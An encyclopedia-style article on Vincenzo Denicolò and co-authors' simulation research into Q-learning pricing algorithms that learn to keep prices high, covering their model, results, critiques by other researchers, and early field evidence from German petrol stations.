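# Vincenzo Denicolò and the research on pricing algorithms that learn to collude

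## Denicolò, his question and the simulated market

Vincenzo Denicolò is an economist, a professor at the University of Bologna and a fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London research charity. His field is industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete. His University of Bologna *Curriculum Vitae* lists three decades of articles on patents and innovation, and two papers with Giacomo Calzolari (2013 and 2015) on exclusive contracts, which bind a buyer to a single supplier. He has also sat on panels advising the European Commission and the UK competition authority. He did his research on pricing algorithms with Calzolari, Emilio Calvano and Sergio Pastorello, who all held posts at Bologna when the main paper came out.

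That paper is Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in the American Economic Review. Airlines have priced seats with software for decades, but older programs applied rules that a programmer wrote. Newer ones learn to set prices by trial and error. Denicolò and his co-authors asked whether several such programs, each pursuing only its own firm's profit, could end up colluding without being told to and with no way to communicate.

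### High prices and collusion

Competition law deals mostly with explicit collusion, in which rivals communicate to agree on a price. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to react to a cut. Most countries, including the United States and those of Europe, do not treat this as illegal. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, the discussion-paper version of the work (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018), attributes this leniency to the beliefs that firms can hardly ever manage tacit collusion and that authorities would struggle to detect it if they did. A strict rule would then punish many innocent firms and catch few guilty ones. Software that colluded reliably would undermine the first belief, which had some support from laboratory experiments with people. In these, two players who cannot talk sometimes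 reach slightly raised prices, while three typically price close to the competitive level.

Economists also distinguish collusion from high prices. Denicolò and his co-authors use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme. Firms respond to high prices with high prices, and to a price cut with retaliation that makes the cut unprofitable. Without such a scheme, two firms can still charge supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above those that a single round of competition would produce. For example, they may not have noticed that undercutting is profitable.

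The computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak ran into this ambiguity in 2008. Their learning programs chose quantities rather than prices and held output below the competitive level, which they called collusion. But output fell even further when the programs had no memory, and so could not retaliate, and gave no weight to the future, so that retaliation could not deter them. That looks more like a failure to learn. The distinction matters in practice because a firm would soon drop software that kept missing profitable price cuts, and better software would make the problem fade, but if programs keep prices high because doing so pays, better software is likely to make the problem worse.

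Neither market data nor theory offered a quick answer. Firms rarely disclose their pricing software, and in 2020 it seemed too difficult to work out mathematically how several programs would behave while learning against one another. (*Learning to Charge More* (2025) has since derived conditions under which firms using the same kind of program keep prices above the competitive level, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge.) So the four economists built the programs and a simulated market to run them in.

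### The market

Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every period both set a price at the same moment. Customers then divide between the two products and buying neither, according to a logit formula, a standard tool for describing real demand. Firm 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where 2 measures the appeal of each product, 0.25 governs how readily customers switch (a smaller number means more switching), and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Profit is the margin times the share. If both firms charge 1.78, each sells to 41.4% of customers and earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323. If one of them drops to 1.70 while the other stays put, its share rises to 49.3% and its profit to 0.345. The temptation to undercut is therefore real but modest.

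The market has two benchmark prices. At the Bertrand-Nash price, neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a one-round game. The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a later study that puts language models into the same market, derives both. With s for one firm's share of customers, the Bertrand-Nash price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), and the monopoly price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s). The formulas differ because a single firm that raises its price loses customers both to its rival and to the option of buying nothing, whereas a joint owner of both products loses only those who stop buying. The Bertrand-Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives the matching profits per firm as 0.223 and 0.337. Customers lose from the higher price too. By the demand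 formula, about 27% of them buy neither product at the monopoly price, compared with about 6% at the Bertrand-Nash price.

Denicolò and his co-authors gave the programs 15 evenly spaced prices to choose from, ranging from 1.43, just under the Bertrand-Nash level, to 1.97, just over the monopoly level. Each program remembers only the prices the two firms charged in the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations.

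### How the programs learn

The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The authors chose it because computer scientists know it well, it has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, and it shares its basic architecture with the programs that mastered Go and chess. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in commercial pricing.

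A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each situation and one column for each price it could charge, which here means 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. Each period the program looks up its row, charges a price, collects the profit, sees which situation comes next, and revises the single entry it has just used:

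Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, and s′ is the situation that follows. max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the new situation's row. The discount factor δ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, and the authors set it at 0.95. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the old estimate, and they most often use 0.15.

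Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and the program now tries 1.70, for which its table holds an estimate of 6.20. It earns 0.345. The next situation is "I charged 1.70, the rival charged 1.78", and suppose the best entry in that row is 6.10. The bracket comes to 0.345 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.14, and the revised entry is 0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × 6.14 = 6.191. The estimate has gone down, even though the cut earned more immediately than holding at 1.78 would have. If the best entry in the next row had been 6.30, the estimate would have risen to about 6.220. A rival's later reaction can affect the program's estimates only by lowering the value of the situations that follow a price cut, which then lowers the entry for the cut itself, one revision at a time.

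A program that always charged the price with the highest entry would get no information about the others. So it picks one of the 15 prices at random with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. The probability of this exploration starts at 100% and falls over time. At the authors' usual setting, β = 0.000004, a program still prices at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. Through random picks alone, it visits each entry about 20 times on average.

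Exploration produces bad prices, and it also makes a program harder for its rival to learn from. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that no program can learn to collude against a rival that prices at random, because such a rival does not respond to a price cut by punishing it. Collusion can therefore develop only as the programs experiment less. Under fairly general conditions, Q-learning is proven to find the best strategy when its environment stays fixed. That guarantee does not apply here, because each program's environment includes another program that keeps changing. Denicolò and his co-authors could only run the simulation and check afterwards whether behaviour had settled.

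They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, usually after hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

### What the programs earn

The authors measure the outcome by the profit gain, which is profit above the Bertrand-Nash level as a share of the gap between Bertrand-Nash and monopoly profit. It is zero under competition and 100% under full collusion. With the usual settings the average is 85%, which gives each firm a profit of 0.223 + 0.85 × (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.320 per period, about 44% more than under competition.

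They varied α and β over a grid of 100 by 100 values to show that this did not depend on a lucky choice of the two. The average gain stayed between 70% and 90%. Prices almost always ended above the Bertrand-Nash level and seldom reached the monopoly level.

Individual sessions varied a good deal. In 28% of them the two programs settled on the same price, and in 37% on two different but constant prices. The rest ended in cycles, mostly of two periods. Sessions with cycles of three or more periods had a somewhat lower gain, 79%, and the authors suspect that these longer cycles reflect how hard it is to coordinate by trial and error alone.

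Other researchers have reproduced the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and found average prices 67% of the way from Bertrand-Nash to monopoly, though they dispute that retaliation explains why prices are high. Their 67% measures price, while the original 85% measures profit. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price, so two firms that both charge a price 67% of the way up earn about 87% of the extra profit they would gain by moving from competitive to monopoly prices.

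### Harder markets

Collusion is about as easy as it can be between two identical firms facing steady demand, so Denicolò and his co-authors changed one feature at a time. The table gives average profit gains from the paper and online appendix by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020).

| Change to the market or the programs | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical firms) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
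| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, moderate swings | 80% |
| Random demand, larger swings | 70% |
| A third firm that enters and leaves at random | 57–58% |
| Products that are perfect substitutes | 77% |
| Memory of two periods | 57% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |

Economic theory predicts the drop with more firms, but part of it comes from the learning method. The table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the authors gave three programs more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain went back up to 75%. The 2018 version suggested that the programs may be better than people at tacit collusion, but the published paper says the authors have no direct comparison and cites newer experiments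 in which three or four people did about as well as the programs.

Unequal costs ought to make collusion harder, since the firms must settle how to split the profit as well as how high to price. The programs' pricing favoured the less efficient firm. When one firm's cost was 0.25, the other firm's profit rose 44% more than its rival's, relative to what each would have earned under competition. Joint profit would be higher if the lower-cost firm took more of the market, but the other firm would then need a side payment, which the programs cannot make. The authors conclude that unequal costs make the coordination less profitable but do not disrupt it.

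In the random-demand runs, the overall level of demand took one of three values each period, and the programs set their prices without knowing which. Entry and exit disrupted collusion more. A third firm joined or left the market with a probability of 0.1% or 0.01% per period, so it stayed for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The gain remained well above zero, but in more than half of these cases a forced price cut was profitable. The same was true of the runs with two-period memory. By the authors' own definition, high prices that a firm could profitably undercut are weak evidence of collusion, so these two rows of the table are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest.

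The result for finer price grids is also less secure than it looks. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of prices from 15 to 100, their price measure fell from 0.64 to 0.24. By the demand formula, that corresponds to a profit gain of under 40%, compared with 70% in the original paper. They trained every pair for two million periods, whereas the original sessions ran until behaviour was stable, and this may account for part of the gap. The gain also depended on starting values. It was 72–73% when the initial tables assumed a competitive rival or an unforgiving one, and 98% when every entry began at the same high number and random exploration was off. Denicolò and his co-authors tested each complication separately, so none of these figures describes a market with several of them at once, a limit they acknowledge.

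### Where collusion should fail

If poor learning caused the high prices, they should also appear in markets where collusion is impossible. The authors built two such markets.

In one simulation, the programs have no memory. Without a record of last period's prices, they cannot react to a price cut, so the only stable outcome is the competitive one. The average gain was 18.5%. This overstates the departure from competition, because the exact Bertrand-Nash price is not among the 15 available, and two firms that both charged the next price up would show a gain of about 12%.

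The other control lowers the discount factor, δ. Retaliation does little to deter a program that gives little weight to future profits, and the gain fell as expected, from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35. In the standard theory, where one price cut ends cooperation for good, full collusion in this market is sustainable only if δ is above about 0.4. Below 0.35, however, the gain rose slightly, which the theory does not predict. The authors attribute this to a side effect of the update rule, which gives new information a weight of roughly α(1 − δ), so a program with a lower δ also overwrites its estimates faster and learns less well.

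Much of the argument depends on these controls. They distinguish the programs from those of Waltman and Kaymak, which restricted output most where collusion made no sense. They also rule out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve collusion, that Q-learning sets prices too high whatever the circumstances. The evidence from the discount factor is the stronger of the two. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.35 multiplies the weight on new information by thirteen, which should make learning worse. If bad learning caused the high prices, the gain should have risen, but it fell steeply over most of the range.

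The memory control is easier to question. A program without memory has a table of 15 entries instead of 3,375, and it settles after about 5,000 periods. This shows that Q-learning finds the competitive price when the problem is small, but not that it would find a profitable price cut in a table more than two hundred times the size. To test that, the authors had to take trained pairs, force one program to cut its price, and record how the other responded.

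## Do the algorithms really punish price cuts?

In this impulse-response test, Calvano and colleagues started from the prices a pair of programs had settled on and forced one program to cut its price for a single period, usually to the price that would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept following its table, and the first went back to following its own in the next period. On average, the rival cut its price too, and both programs then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced program earned less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

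When two programs have settled at a price of 1.78, each firm earns 0.323 per period. If one program is forced to cut its price to 1.58 for one period, it earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. In the next period the rival drops its price by 13% on average, to about 1.55, and the first program also charges about 1.55. At those prices each earns roughly 0.07 less than at 1.78, a loss twice the size of the gain. Further losses follow as prices climb back, and in total the cut lowers the first program's discounted profit by about 3%. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent income of 0.323 is worth 6.46, so the net loss is about 0.19, six times the initial gain.

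This punishment is milder than the textbook grim-trigger strategy, in which a single departure from the agreed price ends cooperation for good. Prices stay above the Bertrand-Nash level of 1.47 even at their lowest point, and they recover. The researchers never saw a grim trigger. They think this is because programs that experiment would soon set one off by accident and then be stuck with low prices.

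They also point to "overshooting". If the forced cut is tiny, from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs still drop their prices to about 1.55 in the next period. They argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away, whereas a punishment would look like this. That would rule out drift in a smooth system, but a Q-learning table is not smooth. Each program learns its entries for "1.74 and 1.78" and "1.78 and 1.78" separately, so similar situations need not produce similar prices. The rival also cuts its price by about 13% whether the forced cut is small or large, which would fit a table that sets a low price in almost any unfamiliar situation.

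A program that is punished for one kind of price cut might still do better in some other way. So Denicolò and his coauthors also computed each program's best response to its partner's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were already playing a best response at the prices they normally charged, and the average shortfall from a best response was 0.2% of profit. Pairs with constant prices passed this check about two-thirds of the time, and pairs whose prices cycled over three or more periods almost never did. The researchers concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained programs, a conclusion that has since become the most doubtful part of the paper.

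### High prices without punishment

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, got prices close to the monopoly level from programs that had no record of past prices and so could not punish a rival for cutting its price. They attributed the high prices to each program updating its estimate only for the price it had charged. When the programs also worked out what other prices would have earned, competition could return. The Bologna programs also update one entry at a time, so their high prices might have had the same cause.

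Denicolò and his co-authors replied twice, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) and *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). They call collusion genuine when retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious when prices stay high because the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They attribute spurious collusion to optimistic starting values. Asker and his co-authors had set every initial estimate far above any profit the market could yield. Any price a program charges then earns less than estimated, so the program lowers its estimate for that price and moves on to one whose estimate has not yet fallen. It tries many prices this way without choosing any at random, but it stops experimenting once its estimates have fallen to the profits it has experienced.

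To test this, they put memoryless programs in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. With random exploration and neutral starting values, the programs almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never went more than one step higher. With optimistic starting values, they settled well above cost. The researchers then gave the programs a one-period memory and varied the discount factor. Programs with optimistic starting values kept prices high even when the discount factor gave almost no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not have deterred them from cutting prices. Programs that explored randomly priced competitively at low discount factors and earned over 80% of monopoly profit at high ones.

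The reply rebuts the charge that updating one entry at a time is enough to produce high prices, but it also casts doubt on one of the team's own results. The 98% profit gain in the 2020 paper came from programs with optimistic starting values, which the paper described as learning to collude almost perfectly. Under the later distinction, calling high prices reached this way collusion requires separate evidence of retaliation.

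Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, used a simpler game to work out a way that programs without memory could sustain cooperation. Two players each hold $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With *g* = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. A player always earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, yet Q-learning programs often contribute most of the time.

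While both programs contribute, each occasionally tries keeping its money, earns $3.80, and raises its estimate of what keeping is worth. Eventually one switches to keeping. The other now earns only $1.80 from contributing, so it soon switches too, and both get $2. Because they now keep their money nearly every period, they update their estimates for keeping quickly, and those estimates fall. They rarely try contributing, so their estimates for it stay close to what they were when both contributed. Before long the estimates for contributing are higher, so both programs contribute again and the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It involves no threat, and it disappears if the programs update all their estimates at the same speed.

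For two programs that start with identical estimates, they derive the exploration rate below which coupling can occur:

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This exploration threshold is 67% for *g* = 1.8 and 18% for *g* = 1.2. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues find it reassuring that coupling needs limited exploration. But 67% is not a low rate, and exploration in their own programs fades to zero, so it eventually falls below any threshold. Their programs probably have better protection in the order of events. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on where the estimates start, and a program that began by acting at random will already have learned not to cooperate. That would explain why the memoryless programs ended up at 1.07. It is still unknown whether coupling contributes to high prices among programs with memory, because the programs in the model have no memory.

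### What the test can identify

Other critics accept that the rival cuts its price but question whether this is punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow when one program raises its price, which would be odd in a cartel because it has no reason to discourage a member from charging more. Some of their programs even settled on outcomes worse than the Bertrand-Nash one and penalised departures from those.

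In the 2023 reply, Denicolò and his co-authors argue that the collusion is still genuine, because grim-trigger strategies also punish any departure, including a price increase. But they admit that they find the punishment of price increases puzzling. A theorist can specify a strategy that punishes every departure, but these programs learn by trial and error, and it is unclear what experience would teach them to punish a rival for a higher price.

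den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the test cannot identify a punishment scheme in the first place. They cut the market down to two prices, the Bertrand-Nash price and the monopoly price, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check one by one. They then describe a pair that passes the test without being collusive. Firm A charges the low price only in the period after it has undercut its rival. Firm B charges the low price only after its rival has undercut it. If A has to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and both then go back to the high one. A gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so the cut does not pay. Yet A never retaliates against anyone, and B could undercut it for ever and earn 9% more.

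So a price drop followed by a recovery does not prove that two strategies are best responses to each other. But this example can hardly explain the 2020 figures. Forcing B to cut its price would immediately show that the pair's strategies are not best responses. If most pairs were like this one, about half of the forced cuts would have been profitable, but fewer than 5% were.

The simulations by den Boer and colleagues are more worrying. Of 1,000 pairs trained with two prices, 41% learned win-stay-lose-shift, which means they charged the high price after both had charged the same price and the low price after their prices had differed. Another 2.4% learned a grim trigger, and both strategies are collusive equilibria. About 53% ended on strategies that were not mutual best responses, and the rest always charged the low price. Across all pairs, both programs charged the high price about 75%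 of the time, so much of the high pricing came from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium.

They also doubt that a firm would gain from using these algorithms. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the discounted total, while training takes hundreds of thousands of periods. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests to the authors that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

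### The best possible deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off in their 1,024 trained pairs and ran several tests on the frozen tables. The original test gave much the same result as before. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 946, or 92% of all pairs. On average, the forced cut gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later. Den Boer and his co-authors had objected that the 2020 averages might hide many pairs with no retaliation, but the count of 1,013 largely rules that out.

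They next forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival responded in the same way, cutting its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 pairs before both programs returned to their earlier prices. The programs' tables explain this. With learning off, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so every path can be traced to its end. In 89% of pairs, every path leads back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting point in 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

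This result, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard as pivotal, is weaker than it looks. The 2020 paper had already reported that 92% of sessions return from every starting point, and presented this as a sign of robust cooperation. Win-stay-lose-shift also brings both firms back to the high price within two periods from any combination of the two prices, yet it is a true equilibrium with real punishment. A pair that always recovers may or may not be deterring price cuts, and the only way to tell is to check whether a cut is profitable.

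Their calculation of those profits is the strongest evidence against the original reading. If one program's table is fixed, the other faces a problem with 225 situations and no learning opponent, which a computer can solve exactly. The best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the program's actual behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were playing an exact best response, and only one pair had both programs doing so. A typical program earns about 0.32 per period, so a 17.5% gain would bring it to about 0.38, more than the 0.337 from full collusion. Undercutting a partner that stayed at 1.78 forever would yield only 0.355. To do better than that, a program has to steer its partner into situations where the partner charges even more than usual while being undercut. These opportunities exist because the programs seldom visit most of the table during training.

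This is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% shortfall in the 2020 paper. Differences in training explain some, but not most, of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4%. More likely, the two teams measured different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check let a program change its price once and then return to its own table, whereas their own check let it change its whole plan. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits a one-step check, because the equations are linear only if the program's later prices are taken as given. But it also calls the result a best response, which normally means the best plan overall, so it is unclear which check the paper used.

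If the check was one-step, the figures are compatible. The 2020 shortfall averaged 1.8% over all 225 situations, including those a pair rarely reaches. With a discount factor of 0.95, a program that could gain that much in every period would end up 20 × 1.8% = 36% better off, so a 17.5% gain from a full plan is not surprising. But a one-step check would also mean that the claim that a clever opponent could hardly exploit the programs is wrong, and that far fewer than half of the sessions were true equilibria. Retaliation still makes a simple price cut unprofitable, and programs mostly try simple cuts when they experiment, but it does not deter a rival that knows the program's table and plans several moves ahead.

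### New partners

Both teams also split up trained pairs and matched the programs with others they hadn't trained with. In the 2020 experiment, the programs kept learning but without random exploration. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso left learning switched off, and their price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 and stayed there. If both firms charged the price that corresponds to 0.134, their profit gain would be about 22%, so the immediate loss of coordination was nearly the same in both experiments.

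They disagree about what the loss means. Two programs that punish departures from different prices would clash, because each would punish the other's usual price, so the loss could occur even if the punishment is genuine. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index fell just as far, to 0.138. The programs therefore need both a shared target price and compatible responses for returning to it, and they acquire those responses only by training together.

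Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had earlier found the same collapse with 20 prices and learning off. They attributed it to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to one opponent. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they also found that high prices persisted after a change of opponent when each program's only input was its own last price. Such a program cannot react to a rival's price cut, so these high prices are not collusion under the definition Denicolò and his co-authors use.

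The low prices that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found with 100 possible prices probably have less to do with punishment than with training time. With 100 prices, the table has a million entries, so two million periods revise each one only about twice on average. Prices averaged about 1.58, which den Boer and colleagues calculate is the best price against a rival that prices at random. The original programs start by assuming such a rival. Nearly all the pairs of programs with 100 prices also ended at the same price, with a standard deviation below 0.003. This suggests that they had barely moved from their starting assumptions. If so, the result is not evidence that collusion breaks down on a fine grid.

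Programs that do not use tables may behave differently. Frick trained a newer type, soft actor-critic, which can charge any price in a range and learns a general pricing rule. In the runs that reached cooperation, he found reward-punishment schemes that discourage price cuts. With a general rule, what the program learns about one price also affects how it responds to nearby prices, so a rival should find fewer untrained responses to exploit. This is harder to check, because with continuous prices there is no list of 225 situations from which to compute the best possible deviation exactly.

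## From the simulation to real markets

In the original simulation, each program saw exactly what its rival had charged. Sellers on Amazon can see their rivals' prices too, but traders in financial or same-day electricity markets often can't see what their rivals are doing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested whether the programs could still collude when a rival's behaviour was partly hidden.

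### Collusion when rivals are hard to watch

Two firms make an identical product at zero cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The market price is d − (q₁ + q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs and the demand level d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Under competition, each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. Under full collusion, each produces 75 and earns 11,250. A firm that raised its output to 95 while its rival stayed at 75 would earn 12,350, so each has an incentive to cheat. The programs choose among 15 output levels from 70 to 105 and remember only last period's price.

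Random demand can hide cheating. If both firms produce 75 and demand is low, the price is 290 − 150 = 140. If demand is high and one firm cheats by producing 95, the price is 310 − 170 = 140 as well.

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out how rational firms could collude even when they can't tell cheating from weak demand. The firms keep output low while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they start a price war by raising output for several periods, then return to cooperation. They have to do this even when weak demand is the likely cause, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame the low price on demand. A program with one period of memory can't follow this plan because it can't count how long the price war has lasted. The war keeps the price below the threshold, so the program would restart it every period.

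The programs in the simulation instead learned to vary the size of the retaliation, producing more when last period's price was lower. Suppose demand stays at 300 and both firms normally produce 80, which gives a price of 140. Each firm adds 0.4 units of output for every unit by which last period's price fell short of 140. If the price drops to 130, each firm produces 84 and the next price is 132. Each then produces 83.2, and the price rises to 133.6. The shortfall shrinks by a fifth each period, so the price war fades without either firm having to count periods. In this example, the price recovers only if each firm adds less than 0.5 units per unit of shortfall.

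The programs' learned strategy, averaged over 1,000 sessions, has this general shape, although individual tables may be more jagged. When the researchers forced one program to produce more, its rival also increased its output, and both gradually returned to their old levels.

Average profit gains were as follows.

| What the programs see | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% |
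| Only the last price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

The random-demand column alone would put the cost of hiding outputs at about 3.5 points. But programs that see only the price also have a smaller table to fill, with 555 entries instead of 3,375. This may help them learn or coordinate, since they did better than the others when demand was steady. The researchers therefore compared how much random demand hurt each kind of program:

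(89.60 − 76.25) − (84.16 − 79.72) = 13.35 − 4.44 = 8.91 points

This difference-in-differences calculation assumes that the smaller table helps equally with steady and random demand, which nobody has tested. With five demand levels from 250 to 350, the gain was 84.42% for programs that saw outputs and 71.93% for those that saw only the price. The paper estimates the loss from hidden outputs here at about 17 points, though its figures give 17.9. This estimate is rougher than the first because the larger-shock runs used 27 output levels, while the steady-demand figures probably come from the 15-level experiment, since they are identical to its results.

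Demand shocks that persist reduce the profit gain less. When the correlation between one period's shock and the next was 90%, the gain was about 86%. Frequent repricing makes such persistence likely, because demand seldom changes completely within an hour. So hiding rivals' prices or outputs, which the paper discusses as a possible remedy, would have left most of the extra profit in place in this market. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) derives mathematical conditions under which learning programs settle on particular equilibria. Both what the programs can observe and the market they operate in affect whether the result is competitive.

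### How long learning takes

The 2020 programs needed at least hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take about 114 years. Firms can change prices faster than that, but each period must be long enough for customers to respond and for the firm to measure the resulting profit.

Denicolò and his co-authors have answered that prices start to rise well before learning ends. In the imperfect-monitoring runs, the outputs the programs would have chosen if they weren't experimenting fell below the competitive level quite early. But after 100,000 periods, or more than 11 years of hourly prices, the 2020 programs were still setting most of their prices at random, which few firms would tolerate.

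Their other answer is that firms can train programs in a simulation before using them. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) note in *Pricing algorithms out of the box* that suppliers often train self-learning tools at least partly in virtual markets. But if two firms train their programs separately, the programs will have no experience with each other, and the 2020 programs had to relearn how to collude with new partners. Relearning took less than a tenth of the original training time, but a tenth of a million hourly periods is still 11 years.

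The authors also suspected that more advanced algorithms would learn faster, and Frick tested this. Frick's soft actor-critic programs also apply each result to nearby prices and can experiment more where they are less certain. In some runs, they reached high prices with working punishments within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly pricing.

But they colluded less than the 2020 programs. Over 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%, compared with an average of 85% for Q-learning. According to Frick, pricing at random over the allowed range gives a gain of 40%, so we can infer little about collusion from a gain of 30% without evidence of how the programs react to each other.

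When Frick forced one program to undercut for a single period, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. Frick treats these cases as successes, but the figure is hard to interpret as the share of runs that collude. It is a share of tests on individual programs, two per run, and it was higher, at 41%, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Bertrand-Nash level. Undercutting is unprofitable at that level anyway, so a program can pass the test without having learned to collude. Failing the test is also weak evidence that a program hasn't learned to collude, since the typical profitable cut raised profit by only hundredths of a percent or less.

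With three firms, the profit gain fell to about 25%. With four firms, punishments made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

Another method, proximal policy optimisation, raised prices faster than any other in Frick's experiments. It brought gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. But those programs charged high prices whatever their rival did. This is spurious collusion, which better learning ought to eliminate.

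Short periods also make the original discount factor seem too low. With a factor of 0.95 per hour, a profit one day away is worth 29% as much as the same profit now. Real firms are far more patient, which in theory makes collusion easier. Frick's programs maximise average profit per period, without discounting.

### When people choose whether to use the software

Firms also have to decide to use a program and then leave it alone. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 200 people make this decision in a laboratory, while another 100 set prices without a program. Two firms sold to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm at any price up to 4. The researchers thought Q-learning was too slow to use during the experiment, so they trained the program beforehand. It had learned to charge 4 as long as its rival did, drop to 1 after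 a price cut, and return to 4 once both had charged 1.

Undercutting this program earns less than cooperating with it in the long run. A person who charges 3 whenever the program charges 4, and then matches its price of 1, alternates between earning 180 and 30, an average of 105 per round, compared with 120 for cooperating. People undercut it anyway, and those who could override its advice did so repeatedly. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the round of play and on whether they could override it, but adoption fell as they gained experience. By the last of the five games, prices were lower in the groups with access to the program than in the group without it.

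Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, fixed the number of algorithms in each market instead of letting people choose. In two-firm markets, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. In three-firm markets, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. The two experiments suggest that simulations in which every firm uses an algorithm overstate the risk of collusion in markets where adoption is voluntary and partial. They are less reassuring about markets where every firm has permanently delegated pricing to an algorithm.

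### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). Germany publishes petrol prices in great detail, and pricing software became widely available to its stations in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from how prices moved.

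*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary by Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, describes the method. The team looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often the price changed in a day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving.

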